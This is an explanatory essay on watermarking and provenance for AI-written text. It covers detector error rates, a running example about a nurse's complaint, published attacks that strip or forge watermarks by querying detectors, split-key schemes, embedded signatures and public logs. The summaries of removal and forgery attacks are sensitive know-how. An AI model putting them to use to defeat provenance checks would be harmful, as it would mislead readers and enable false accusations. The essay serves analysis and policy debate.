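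The false positive rate matters just as much. OpenAI published its detection figures for a target rate of 1%, whereas the threshold of z = 4 in the red-green scheme gives about 3 in 100,000. If a detector with that threshold still caught 90% of the marked essays, about 97% of its flags would be right even when Claude wrote only one essay in 1,000. However, a stricter threshold makes the detector miss more short and edited texts. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its help page gives an error rate for Claude's detector, so an outsider can't calculate how often its flags are right.

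### An author who wants to show that no machine was involved

If the nurse wrote the complaint without help and the hospital claims that a chatbot wrote it, she would want a test to clear her. But Anthropic says that its key can't confirm that a person wrote a text.

According to OpenAI figures reported by 樊 (2026) in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号*, the detector found the watermark in 92% of unedited 400-token texts, 66% after a tenth of the words were replaced with synonyms, and 17% after a quarter were replaced. Suppose 500 of 1,000 texts came from ChatGPT, and a quarter of the words in each of those had been replaced with synonyms. The detector would miss 415 of them and correctly clear 495 of the 500 human-written texts. Of the texts it cleared, 46% would have come from ChatGPT, compared with 50% of the original 1,000.

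That calculation also assumes that ChatGPT was the only AI model that could have written the text. A negative result from OpenAI is no evidence about whether another company's model wrote it. OpenAI warns that even its public tool for images and audio can miss files made with the company's own models.

The forged second complaint is even harder to dispute. The nurse could have written it by hand if it tests negative for Claude, and any Claude user, including her, could have produced it if it tests positive. Since the watermark contains no account information, neither result can show whether the complaint came from her or the forger. Anthropic might be able to search its records for the text, but finding nothing in her account wouldn't rule out a second account, a deleted chat or another company's chatbot.

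### Someone accused on the strength of a test

Now suppose the nurse did draft the real complaint with Claude. A newspaper with access to the detector tests the complaint and gets a positive result. The hospital then announces that AI made it all up.

The result doesn't support that announcement, because it concerns the choice of words and not whether the ward was short of staff. Xiang Li, first author of the textGrain paper, told 樊 that a watermark is a lead for further checking and can't measure how much of a text a machine wrote. The Code allows providers to include such a proportion in their results, but an accused person should be wary of one based on a watermark alone.

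Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* describes Claude users who fear that a detected mark will make others assume AI did all the work. It also quotes a commenter who thinks the only reason to object to watermarks is "to lie to people". But the nurse may have a good reason to object, such as writing in her second language, and a flag doesn't show that she broke a rule. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that the Act exempts ordinary editing from its marking duty, while Claude's mark can also appear on text that the model only proofread.

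#### Whether ordinary people should have the detector

Rijo reports that OpenAI is keeping its text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations. The worry is reasonable. A teacher who reads that a detector has a 1% false positive rate may conclude that a flagged student is 99% certain to have cheated, when the true figure could be 48% or 8%. In an OpenAI survey that Willison (2024) discusses, 69% of ChatGPT users believed that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations. Wider access would also mean more tests, and so more false flags in total.

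The reply is that accused people need the same evidence as their accusers. Educational organisations can apply to use Anthropic's detector but individual students can't, so a university can test an essay and open a disciplinary case while the student has no way to examine the result. Working for a listed organisation also doesn't ensure that someone understands statistics, and the teacher who confused 1% with 99% could well be one of the verified experts. The restriction reduces the number of accusations, but those that remain tend to come from institutions with power over the person they accuse.

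The reply seems stronger on this point, at least for people who already face an accusation. They need the signed file, the score, the threshold, the error rate for texts of that length, and the number of other texts the accuser tested, but they don't need an unlimited detector. If the hospital had somebody check 1,000 forum posts and then produced the one that tested positive, the flag would be very weak evidence.

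Letting the accused person choose passages for the provider to test would also help. Retesting the whole text is useless, because the same words and key give the same score. Testing each paragraph separately might show that the signal comes from one paragraph that an accused student quoted from a chatbot and labelled as a quotation. Short passages give weaker evidence, so this works best with long texts. Sub-measure 2.1.2 gives an accused person none of this, and the signed file goes only to whoever ran the test.

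Until that changes, the nurse's best chance of an independent test is to ask someone on the list, such as a journalist, a fact-checker or a civil society group, to apply for access and test the complaint for her. She would have to show the text to one more party, but that matters little once she has posted it.

### The provider as judge in its own case

Every test of Claude's text depends on Anthropic's key, and Anthropic may have a stake in the answer.

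Suppose the complaint names a wrong drug dose and the hospital sues the nurse for defamation. She replies that her draft had the right dose and that Claude changed it while tidying her sentences. Anthropic runs the test and reports no watermark. The report may be honest, since a light edit leaves little to detect. But Anthropic also benefits from a negative result, because a positive one would connect its product with the error. Without the key, the court can't check whether the report is honest.

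A provider benefits from a high detection rate if it has to convince regulators that its watermark works, but from a low one if it worries about losing customers. In the survey discussed by Willison, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it introduced watermarks and a rival didn't. Willison concluded that watermarking puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. The EU's rules have weakened that argument by putting the same duty on rivals that serve the EU market, but users can still move to an open model that doesn't mark its output.

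A company can influence what its detector reveals without lying about a particular text. It sets the detection threshold, which determines the balance between missed watermarks and false accusations. It decides which researchers have a legitimate need for access, including those who want to publish the detector's error rates. It can also call an inconvenient result inconclusive, which will often be true for a short text.

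Under the Code, a provider can't easily deny a result it has signed, and market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce the AI Act, can review a signatory's internal tests. Such a review may show that a detector flags too many human texts in general, but a court can't use it to determine whether the detector was right about the text in a particular complaint. Cryptographic proofs could let a provider back up a single result without revealing its key. Until courts have such evidence, they would be wise to treat the provider as an interested witness.

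### What a user can keep as evidence

In the dispute about the drug dose, the saved chat would be far more useful than the watermark because it would show the dose in the nurse's draft and the dose in Claude's answer. Users can collect evidence like this without anyone's permission, though each kind has weaknesses.

| What the nurse keeps | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| An export of her chats | Her prompts, and the words that came back | It is an ordinary file that she could have edited, and it leaves out chats she has deleted |
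| A shared link to the chat | The same exchange, on the provider's own website | Anyone with the link can read her prompts, and the page can disappear |
| Drafts and version history | How the text grew, with dates | Somebody could have typed out a chatbot's answer by hand |
| A copy of her data, which EU law lets her request from the provider | What the provider has on file about her | It can take a month or longer, and it covers only what the provider still holds |

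A shared link is harder to fake than an export because the provider hosts the page, but it can still mislead. Someone could paste in a text and tell the chatbot to repeat it, though a careful reader would notice this in the prompt. They could also put the text in the account's custom instructions, which a shared page may not display. Sharing a link also carries a privacy risk. In the summer of 2025, shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results after users had ticked a box that made the conversations discoverable. OpenAI then withdrew the option.

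Drafts are the best evidence for someone who used no chatbot, because they are the only item in the table that records how the text was written. A version history with two weeks of false starts, deleted paragraphs and corrected shift times would be tedious to fake. A history that shows 500 tokens pasted at once at 21:14 doesn't help the nurse, even if she first wrote them by hand. She can make her drafts more convincing by emailing them to a colleague or union representative as she goes, so that someone else has dated copies she can't alter.

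Chat records can't do the same for the nurse, because an export with no trace of the forged complaint shows only that it wasn't in that account's remaining chats. They are much more useful when she admits using Claude and wants to show what it did.

Using any of this evidence also conflicts with her wish to stay anonymous. The chat that could prove which dose she wrote could also lead the police to her account. Deleting it would protect her from them but leave her without a defence against the hospital's version of events. To disown the forged complaint in public, she may have to admit to writing the real one. She could instead give her drafts and an export to a journalist who agrees to protect her identity and can report that the author of the first complaint denies writing the second.

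## Deciding whether to release the detector to everyone

If Anthropic let everyone use its text detector, the nurse could test both complaints herself instead of asking a journalist. The hospital and whoever forged the second complaint could test them too. For now, each company can decide whether to release its detector, because the EU's Code lets providers keep text detectors closed. Verfassungsblog (2026) describes this as an exception to a default of public access.

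The usual reason for refusing is that a detector lets attackers test their changes. Someone trying to remove a watermark can check each version and stop as soon as the text no longer tests positive, instead of guessing when they have rewritten enough. A forger can change a human-written text until it tests positive. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) carried out both attacks on a detection service. They found that a robust watermark makes forgery easier, because a text can test positive even if many of its words don't fit the pattern.

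*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) calls a watermark publicly detectable only if its detector contains no secret and unlimited access to the detector does no harm. The watermarks in Claude and Gemini don't meet that standard, because the key used to find the pattern can also be used to produce it. In practice, deciding whether to release their detectors means estimating how much harm that would do.

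### Measuring what a detector gives away

Milis and colleagues, from Meta and the University of Maryland, published the first systematic measurements in October 2026. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to generate watermarked answers to 1,000 questions from a collection of Reddit posts. These answers averaged 360 tokens. For the forgery tests, they used 1,000 human-written answers, which averaged 220 tokens.

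They attacked these texts in two ways. Either a smaller model rephrased the whole text, or a program replaced individual words with plausible alternatives.

The attackers had one of four levels of access. At the first, they had no detector, like most people today. At the second, the detector returned only a yes-or-no verdict. At the third, it returned a p-value, the probability that an unmarked text would score at least as high. At the fourth, it returned a score for every token, which shows which tokens provide the evidence of a watermark.

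An attack succeeded if the detector ended up with the wrong answer, at a threshold that wrongly flags one unmarked text in 1,000. The researchers measured separately how much each attack had changed the text. These are the success rates for Aaronson's scheme:

| Attack | No detector | Yes-or-no verdict | Score for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by replacing 10% of the words | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
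| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forgery by replacing 10% of the words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

Access to the detector's verdict made the watermark somewhat easier to remove, but rephrasing already removed it 70% of the time without a verdict. Access also let attackers stop sooner, with less damage to the text. Across the four watermarks in this comparison, the average change from rephrasing fell from 0.054 to 0.046, on a scale where 0 means the text is unchanged.

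When the detector returned only a verdict, forgeries succeeded at close to the rate expected by chance. If the false positive rate is one in 1,000, someone who submits five unmarked versions has about a 0.5% chance of getting at least one false positive. After 1,000 independent attempts, that chance would be 63%, so the protection disappears if the provider allows unlimited attempts. A provider can limit the number of queries. Milis and colleagues also suggest that the detector could answer at random when a score is close to the threshold, although honest users with borderline texts would then get random answers too.

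A p-value is nearly as useful to an attacker as token scores, because the attacker can compare the p-values of two slightly different texts to estimate how much the change affects detection. This takes at least twice as many queries, so query limits help here as well.

Milis and colleagues conclude that their results rule out releasing a detector that shows token scores. Publishing the full key would expose the same scores, because anyone with the key can calculate them. According to Rijo, OpenAI's restricted detector reports only whether it finds a watermark. Anthropic describes the result of checking with its key as a likelihood. If its detector returns a precise number, a public version would help attackers considerably more than one that gives only a verdict.

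### Releasing one of two keys

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise that splits the watermark between two keys. The provider releases a detector for one key and keeps the other secret. Meta's TextSeal watermark already has two keys, and its software chooses between them at random for each token.

Suppose the software uses the red-green scheme with a public key and a private key, each with its own green lists covering half the vocabulary. It uses each key for 250 of the 500 tokens in the nurse's complaint. If 80% of the tokens are green under the key used to choose them, then 200 of the 250 tokens chosen with the public key are green. About 125 of the 250 tokens chosen with the private key will also be green under the public key by chance. The public detector therefore counts about 325 green tokens, which gives a z-score of 6.7.

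The private key gives the same count. If the provider combines both counts, it finds 650 green results where it would expect 500, for a z-score of 9.5. A single key would have given 13.4. Splitting the watermark therefore weakens the provider's evidence somewhat and halves the z-score available to the public detector.

#### How the provider looks for tampering

The provider's private detector runs two tests. The first combines the evidence from both keys to decide whether the text is watermarked. The second compares the evidence from the two keys. Someone who relies on the public detector can deliberately change only the public score, so forged text tends to have too much evidence under the public key relative to the private key, and text with its watermark removed tends to have too little.

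Let d₁ be the first token's score under the public key minus its score under the private key, and so on for all n tokens. The imbalance is

T = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

If nobody has tampered with the text, the keys are interchangeable, and each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The software flips the signs at random 50,000 times and checks how often the total is at least as extreme as the real T. If this happens in no more than about 1 in 1,000 trials, it flags the text. The test works only if the provider uses each key equally often, because otherwise one key would tend to score higher even in an untouched text.

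Suppose the forger wrote the second complaint by hand and it is also 500 tokens long. At first, about 250 tokens are green under each key. The forger then uses the public detector to raise the public count to 325, the same as in the real complaint, while the private count stays near 250. The combined count is 575, which gives a z of 4.7, so the forgery passes the provider's first test. The second test flags it because the gap between the counts is 75, while the random sign flips typically give a total of about 16.

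In *The Forensic Cost of Watermark Removal*, Evennou and Kijak (2026) similarly found that attacks that removed image watermarks without visible damage left statistical traces that a classifier could recognise.

#### What the private tests catch

Milis and colleagues tried the split on TextSeal. The last column of this table shows how often an attack got past both private tests:

| Attack | Fooled the public detector | Fooled the combined test | Passed both private tests |
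|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing, no detector | 92% | 82% | 82% |
| Removal by rephrasing, token scores | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Removal, 10% of words, no detector | 32% | 7% | 7% |
| Removal, 10% of words, token scores | 99.8% | 79% | 32% |
| Removal, 20% of words, no detector | 63% | 27% | 27% |
| Removal, 20% of words, token scores | 99.9% | 99% | 3% |
| Forgery, 10% of words, token scores | 56% | 23% | 18% |
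| Forgery, 20% of words, token scores | 99% | 85% | 19% |
| Forgery, 40% of words, token scores | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0% |

Token scores help an attacker who changes few words. Heavier editing makes the imbalance obvious, and the attacker would then do better without the detector. Across the 15 forgery attacks the researchers tried, an average of 52.5% of forgeries fooled the public detector and 9.3% passed both private tests.

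Editing without a detector weakens both halves of the watermark about equally, so the imbalance test almost never flags it. The nurse can therefore revise her complaint without appearing to have tampered with it, but the test also does nothing to stop ordinary paraphrasing.

Each test wrongly flags one text in 1,000, so out of a million posts that people wrote themselves, the provider would flag about 1,000 as watermarked and about another 1,000 as texts whose watermark somebody had removed. The second mistake could do more harm, because it suggests that the writer used a chatbot and then tried to hide it.

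A genuine watermarked text can also look forged. This happened to 0.17% of 5,992 untouched texts, close to the intended rate. A provider could bring the total error rate for unmarked text back to one in 1,000 by halving the error rate of each test, but it would then miss slightly more tampering.

#### An attacker who expects the second test

These results come from attackers who ignored the imbalance test. Milis and colleagues also tried attackers who knew about it and pushed the public score only slightly past the threshold. When these attackers forged texts by replacing words, up to 44.7% of the forgeries passed both private tests, compared with 18.8% for attackers who ignored the imbalance test and could replace the same share of words. When they rephrased texts to remove the watermark, they succeeded up to 98.7% of the time, compared with about 81% without a detector.

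The red-green example shows why a careful forger is hard to stop. At 500 tokens, the combined test flags a text with about 49 more green results than expected, and the second test flags a gap of about 49 between the public and private counts. Suppose the forger stops at 50 extra green tokens under the public key. If the private count is 5 above average, the combined excess is 55 and the gap is only 45, so the forgery succeeds. If the private count is 5 below average, the combined excess is 45 and the forgery fails. The forger can't see the private count, so the forgery succeeds about half the time.

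One successful forgery in the paper started from a human-written answer that was lucky in this way. Before the attack, the answer already had a combined score that only about three in 1,000 unmarked texts would reach.

This kind of forgery requires at least a p-value, because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how far a text is past the threshold. When attackers had only a verdict and replaced words to remove the watermark, the imbalance test never flagged the edited texts, because the attackers had weakened both halves alike. The provider's two keys still gave it more evidence than the public detector had. So if a provider offers only verdicts, the split helps mainly by hiding some of the evidence from attackers.

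### Which results may not carry over

The best attack depends on the watermark. With token scores, replacing a tenth of the words produced a successful forgery 56.3% of the time under Aaronson's scheme but only 1.3% under the red-green scheme. Rephrasing succeeded 78.6% of the time under the red-green scheme and 20.8% under Aaronson's. A provider can't assume that the figures for another company's watermark apply to its own.

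The researchers' comparison of access levels didn't include SynthID-Text with a single key, which matters for Claude and Gemini. They did build a split-key version, and the private tests caught many attacks that used token scores. They didn't test OpenAI's textGrain because it came out only days before the paper.

Some forgers may not need a detector, because they can learn the pattern from a large collection of watermarked texts. In the experiments, this worked for most texts when the watermark combined its key with the previous two tokens. These forgeries also didn't upset the balance between the keys. When the watermark used the previous three tokens, forgery worked at most 3% of the time. Anthropic says only that Claude's watermark uses "a few words that come before", so an outsider can't tell how much this difference matters for Claude.

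The researchers repeated some tests with two other small models and found similar forgery rates. The rates varied more across 17 languages, though the researchers tested fewer than 100 texts in each. When attackers with token scores replaced up to a fifth of the words, 7% of the English forgeries passed both private tests, compared with 28% of the Hungarian and 36% of the Pashto forgeries.

Text length could affect the argument for release more than language does. Milis and colleagues argue that a public detector adds little to the risk of watermark removal because rephrasing already works without one. In their tests, rephrasing without a detector worked on short texts but much less often on long ones. Moderate rephrasing got past both private tests 75% of the time at about 300 tokens, 52% at 600, 10% at 1,500 and 0.2% at 3,000. More aggressive rephrasing still succeeded 15% of the time at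 3,000 tokens.

Keeping the detector secret may protect the watermark far better in a long report than in a forum post, and access to a detector could help an attacker much more. The tests on longer texts covered only attackers without a detector, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

### What a public detector would mean for users

Milis and colleagues treat anyone who removes a watermark as an attacker. That would include the nurse if she edited her complaint to hide the chatbot's part in it. If anyone could run the detector, it would help her against the hospital, because she could edit the complaint until it no longer tested positive and know that the hospital would get the same result.

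The public detector could mislead a user about whether the police can still detect the watermark in her text, since they might have access to the private detector. In one experiment, a program replaced up to 40% of the words in each text and stopped as soon as the public detector no longer flagged it. Of the resulting texts, 99% passed the public detector, but the provider's combined test still recognised about nine in ten. When the program made three times as many changes, within the same 40% limit, the private tests still caught about three in ten.

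The public key alone can miss a watermark that the provider can detect, even in unedited text. From the first 100 tokens of an answer, the public key detected 25% of the watermarked texts, while both keys together detected 58%.

#### Letting strangers test each other's writing

If the detector's verdicts were public, any teacher or employer could get them too. A query limit would make mass testing harder while still letting the nurse check one complaint, but her manager could check it too.

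Milis and colleagues measured the risk to the watermark, which looks small when the detector returns a verdict and limits queries. They didn't measure the harm to people whose writing strangers would test. A provider could accept all their figures and still keep its detector closed to protect users' privacy.

Wider access to the detector would be useful. Software agents increasingly write emails on people's behalf, and Milis and colleagues imagine a recipient checking whether an agent wrote a message. A platform could also build several companies' detectors into one tool, so readers wouldn't have to guess which one to use. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) found that no method of marking text can meet the requirement for interoperability unless providers agree among themselves and with regulators.

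This second benefit is hard to reconcile with the case for giving attackers as little information as possible. If the provider keeps the detector on its own servers, it can limit queries and return only verdicts. If it gives a platform the public key, the platform and anyone else who obtains a copy can calculate token scores. A provider can also close an online service that causes trouble, but it can't take back a published key. It could use a new key for future text, but the old one would still expose that half of the watermark in all the text already marked with it.

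#### How much detail to give an accused person

Releasing only verdicts is safer than also releasing token scores or p-values, but a verdict alone gives an accused person little help in contesting the result. Token scores could show which paragraph the evidence comes from, and a p-value would show whether a text only just passed the threshold. Both would also help a forger if the provider offered them to everyone.

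The provider could offer everyone a verdict but release the full scores only in a dispute, and only for the disputed text. One set of scores reveals much less than unlimited access to scores, because the attacks depend on testing many possible changes. Milis and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, but it would give the accused person useful evidence, and the risk seems modest.

#### Forgery against someone who never used the model

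Suppose the nurse wrote the complaint herself, without a chatbot. A manager who wants to discredit her could change a few words, checking each version with a permissive public detector until one tested positive, then circulate that version as proof that a chatbot wrote the complaint. Readers might not notice that "understaffed" had become "short-staffed".

Her best defence would be the original. If she had posted it publicly or sent a dated copy to a colleague, anyone could compare the two versions and run the public detector on both. Public access to the detector would help her refute a forgery, but it could also have helped the manager make one. If the detector returned only a verdict and strictly limited queries, the manager would have little chance of success.

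The split-key design protects her less than the figures suggest. The private tests might expose the manager's version as a forgery, but only if somebody ran them, and a colleague who saw a positive public result might never request them. If the manager knew how to avoid the imbalance test, the private detector might confirm the false accusation.

Milis and colleagues suggest that providers license the full detector to trusted partners such as regulators, social media platforms and plagiarism services. This would let more organizations check the public detector's result, but the provider would still choose which ones. The nurse would know that the public detector had flagged the text, but would have to take someone else's word that the private one disagreed.

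The private key also limits what a user can check about her own privacy. If one public key detected the watermark in text from every account, users could confirm that they shared that key. But the provider could still give each account its own private key, and users couldn't check whether it had.

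## Letting anyone verify a text with signatures or public logs

Releasing a detector for a watermark like Claude's is risky because the key that finds the pattern can also produce it. Cryptographers can separate the two abilities, so anyone can check a text but only the provider can mark one. For now, everyone outside Anthropic and Google has to rely on the companies' own statements about what their marks contain and how well they work. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) argue in *Watermarks Without Verification* that the failure of governance is this reliance, not watermarking itself.

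Digital signatures are the usual way to let anyone check a text without also letting them mark one. The provider creates a private key and a matching public key. It keeps the private key and uses it to turn a message into a signature, a short string of bits. It publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature belongs to that message. Nobody can feasibly sign a new message without the private key, however many signed messages they have seen. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails.

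A signature is normally stored alongside the text, for example in a file, so it gets lost when someone copies the words into a forum post. To survive copying, the signature on the nurse's complaint would need to be inside its wording.

### Hiding a signature in the choice of words

Fairoze and colleagues first published a way to do this in 2023. Their software works as follows:

1. The model writes a short opening as usual. In the experiments, this was 16 or 32 characters, such as "I am writing to " with its final space.
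2. The software computes a hash of the opening, a short code that depends on every character, and signs it with the private key. The signature has 328 bits.
3. It scrambles these bits using another hash of the opening, so that they look random.
4. The model writes the next 16 characters, and the software hashes this block. If the hash matches the next bits of the scrambled signature, the block stays. If not, the model tries again.
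5. The software repeats this until the text contains the whole signature.

Suppose the next two bits are 10. The model generates "report a serious", which hashes to 01, so the software discards it. The model then generates "raise a concern ", which hashes to 10, so the software keeps it. Two bits have four possible values, so a block takes four attempts on average.

To verify a text, a reader's software hashes the opening, reads the bits from the blocks that follow, unscrambles them and checks the signature with the public key. The software doesn't need the model or any secret, so the reader doesn't have to send the text to anyone.

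The method stalls when the model has only one sensible way to continue. In an example from Fairoze and colleagues, a sentence about the largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period has reached "Tyrannosaurus", so the next word will be "Rex", whatever it hashes to. The software therefore adds redundancy to the signature, which grows from 328 to 360 bits. It can then accept the closest match for up to two difficult blocks, and the reader's software corrects the errors. In the experiments, this removed most of the very long waits.

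### How long a signed text has to be

The number of characters needed to hold the signature depends on the block length and on how many bits each block has to match. A 360-bit signature, with two bits and 16 characters per block, takes up 180 blocks, or 2,880 characters. The opening adds another 16 characters.

| Characters per block | Bits per block | Characters for one signature | Tokens | Average attempts per block |
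|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 5,792 | About 2,000 | 4 |
| 16 | 2 | 2,896 | About 1,000 | 4 |
| 16 | 5 | 1,168 | About 400 | 32 |

The token counts in the top two rows come from the experiments and correspond to about 2.9 characters per token. The last row is projected at the same rate because nobody tested five bits per block.

The nurse's 500-token complaint is too short for either of the tested settings. The signature would fit at five bits per block, but the model would have to write 32 versions of each block on average, and a 16-character block may not have 32 sensible versions. An incomplete signature is useless, while a statistical watermark's evidence builds up gradually, so it doesn't have this problem.

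Checking took about 0.01 seconds when the software knew where the signature began, but writing signed text was much slower. Brimhall, Weller and colleagues (2024), in *A Waterlog for Detecting and Tracing Synthetic Text from Large Language Models*, cite up to 17 minutes for a text from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and extrapolate to 15 hours for one with 70 billion. They were promoting a rival system, and they simply scaled up the time for unoptimised code. The software could try several versions of a block at once, and on average it needs to generate only four times as much text as it keeps, but that is still expensive for a company that serves hundreds of millions of people.

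Signing doesn't seem to make the text worse. GPT-4 Turbo rated 250 completions for each setting, and the average scores for signed and ordinary text all fell between 27 and 40 out of 100. Scores were low even without a watermark, so the test might have missed a small loss of quality.

### What the proof covers

Fairoze and colleagues prove three properties, assuming the model has enough choice in each block. Without the public key, nobody can feasibly tell signed text from ordinary text. Any signature that the software embeds successfully will verify. Nobody can make a text verify unless it shares a stretch of a certain length with a text the provider signed.

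That last guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the stretch in question is only as long as the opening, which is 16 characters with the shorter setting. The provider signs only the opening and embeds the signature in the text that follows, so that later text is not itself signed.

Suppose the nurse's complaint were longer and had a valid signature on "I am writing to ". Anyone can read the signature bits from the rest of the text, so a forger could keep those 16 characters and have a small model on a home computer write a different complaint, retrying each block until it hashed to the same bits. The new text would pass verification, although the provider had never produced it. The forger wouldn't need the nurse's complaint, since they could ask the chatbot for something harmless with the same opening.

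Fairoze and colleagues describe a version of this attack and make it harder by making each block's hash depend on all earlier blocks. A forger then can't replace just one block in the middle, but can still rewrite the text from left to right, as the provider's software wrote it. Brimhall and colleagues also conclude that someone could reuse a signature in their own text. Signing a longer opening would force the forger to copy more genuine text, but would also make the text longer.

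### One corrected typo removes the signature

If the nurse changes a letter in the opening, the signature no longer matches it. If she changes a letter further on, that block and all later ones hash differently, and each of their bits comes out right only half the time. The redundancy can correct a couple of bad blocks, but not a hundred. So a correction almost anywhere destroys the signature, as does an extra comma, because it shifts every later block by one character. Making each block's hash depend on the earlier blocks slows forgers down, but it also makes the signature more fragile.

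A long document can hold several signatures, and detection needs only one intact copy. The proof guarantees detection if an unbroken stretch about twice the length of a signature survives, which is around 2,000 tokens at the shorter setting. A 10,000-token report would have room for about ten signatures, and an editor who fixed one typo in each would remove them all. A statistical watermark would usually survive such light editing.

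Fairoze and colleagues acknowledge that the mark is easy to destroy and recommend the method for long texts where its fragility doesn't matter. They suggest adding redundancy to the opening as well as the signature. If the error-correcting code could handle an error rate of 10%, the mark would survive the replacement of 10% of the words. But the known codes that also handle inserted and deleted words are less efficient, so the text would have to be even longer.

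Other researchers want to change the signature itself. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) traces the problem to ordinary signatures, which fail after any change to the signed text, and conjectures that signatures can be made to survive small changes. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) develops this idea by having the software sign each block of text with a signature that still verifies after small changes, then hide that signature in the next block. The drawback for the nurse is that the provider's signature could also survive a small but dangerous edit, such as changing a drug dose from 5 mg to 50 mg.

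*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* applies a similar approach to images. The provider signs a numerical summary of what the image shows, and the checker compares the summary with the image. Milis and colleagues conclude that this is possible in principle but impractical until such summaries become more robust.

### DHMark and its public register

DHMark, which Fu and colleagues published in August 2026, puts a short number in the text and keeps the long signature in a public register.

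For each text, the provider picks a random 32-bit number, then signs and publishes a record that contains it. The software computes 96 new bits from this number. Each new bit depends on three bits of the number, and is 0 if an even number of them are ones and 1 otherwise. While the model writes, a cryptographic function assigns each candidate token to one of the 96 bits and gives the token a value of 0 or 1. The software prefers tokens whose value matches their assigned bit. If no suitable token matches, it lets the model choose freely.

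A 2,000-token text therefore contains about 21 votes on each question. The checker takes the majority for each question and compares the results with the records in the register. An unmarked text should agree with any particular record on about half the questions, and a marked one on considerably more. A few wrong votes have little effect, so the nurse could correct her typos without removing the mark.

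Fu and colleagues tested this with a small Llama model and 30 prompts. The detector accepted all 30 unedited texts of 2,000 tokens. It accepted 29 after the researchers deleted or replaced a tenth of the tokens at random, and all 30 after they cut a quarter from the middle. At 500 tokens, the length of the nurse's complaint, it accepted every unedited text, but only 24 after random deletions. The researchers didn't try paraphrasing or translation, and they didn't measure the quality of the writing.

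The results for unmarked text are poor evidence of how often the method would wrongly flag a person's writing. The detector rejected all 90 texts that it should have rejected, even though about half of all unmarked texts should reach its threshold of 50% agreement by chance. It also rejected all 90 when the researchers lowered the threshold to 30%, which nearly every unmarked text should reach. The paper doesn't explain these results.

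The paper's own security theorem applies only to thresholds above 50%. For n questions and a threshold θ, the chance that an unmarked text matches a given record is at most

e^(−2n(θ − 0.5)²).

With 96 questions and a threshold of 70%, the risk of a false match is about one in 2,200. At that threshold, the detector missed one of the 30 unedited texts. The risk grows with the number of records the checker tries. Keeping the overall error rate to one in 1,000 across a million records requires a threshold of about 83%, according to the formula.

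#### What a positive result would mean

Fu and colleagues claim only that a text contains enough evidence of a mark that the provider authorised. They don't claim that the provider's model wrote the whole document or that nobody else could have produced the evidence. If anyone can work out which answer each token gives, anyone can pick tokens to fit a number already in the register.

Preventing this requires a function whose results everyone can check but only the provider can compute in advance. DHMark's prototype uses a placeholder for that function, so its tests show that the voting tolerates edits, but not that the scheme can prevent forgery while letting everyone check.

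#### The prompt problem

DHMark ties each mark to what the paper calls a public context, which includes the prompt, the model's name and its settings. In the tests, the detector rejected marked texts when it had the wrong context. A patient who reads the nurse's complaint online doesn't have her prompt, so he couldn't check the mark. The nurse could publish the prompt, but it may identify her. A practical version would have to leave the prompt out of the context.

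Each text also contains its own number, and the provider could keep a private table linking each number to the account that received the text. Fu and colleagues suggest putting details such as the time in the public record, which would let the hospital see when the nurse got her draft.

### Publishing a log instead of marking the text

Brimhall and colleagues question the need for a watermark, since an investigation will usually require the provider's records anyway. They propose making those records trustworthy by having the provider add an entry to a public log for every answer, without changing the answer's wording. This would satisfy writers like Gruber, who object to any interference with the choice of words.

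The waterlog uses ideas from a system that lets browsers and website owners see which security certificates have been issued. The log's software hashes all the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. Anyone can save this final hash. If the operator later alters or removes an entry, the recomputed final hash won't match the saved one. To prove that an entry is in a log of 8 million entries, the operator needs to supply only 23 hashes.

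Each log entry has two parts. One is a fingerprint of the answer that lets people search for similar texts. The other is a hash of a random number and whatever details the provider chooses, such as the prompt and the user's account. Outsiders can't read the details from the hash, but the provider can later prove what they were by revealing them and the random number. It can't substitute other details, such as someone else's account, after making the entry.

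The system depends on the provider logging its answers honestly, so the user receives proof of the log entry along with the answer and can complain if it is missing. An operator could also show different versions of the log to different people, so users need to compare the final hashes they have seen.

#### How the search finds a rewritten text

An ordinary hash would change completely if the nurse replaced one word. The waterlog instead starts with a vector of the text's meaning, as in one of the searches by Krishna and colleagues, and compares it with 1,024 random directions. For each direction, it records a 1 if the vector points roughly the same way and a 0 if it doesn't. If the angle between two texts' vectors is θ degrees, the chance that they agree on any one bit is

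1 − θ/180.

Two vectors 18 degrees apart would agree on about 90% of the bits, or 922 of the 1,024. Unrelated vectors at right angles would agree on about half.

Comparing the complaint with every entry would take too long, so the software forms 478 different groups of 31 bits. It rounds each group to the nearest pattern in a fixed list and uses the result as an address in that group's lookup table. Because of the rounding, two groups that differ in a single bit sometimes get the same address. In the tests, a stored text counted as a match if it shared an address with the submitted text in at least 304 of the 478 tables.

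Brimhall and colleagues compared this search with a red-green watermark, setting both to flag 1% of unmarked texts. These are the detection rates for open-ended text from OPT-13B, an older open model:

| Change to the text | Watermark | Waterlog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100% |
| Synonyms for half the words | 83.1% | 91.7% |
| Misspellings in half the words | 70.0% | 86.3% |
| Paraphrase of the whole text | 63.7% | 88.4% |

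The waterlog did much worse than the watermark when the researchers cut more than half of a text, because the rest no longer had the same overall meaning. If the nurse posted only her last paragraph, the search might miss it.

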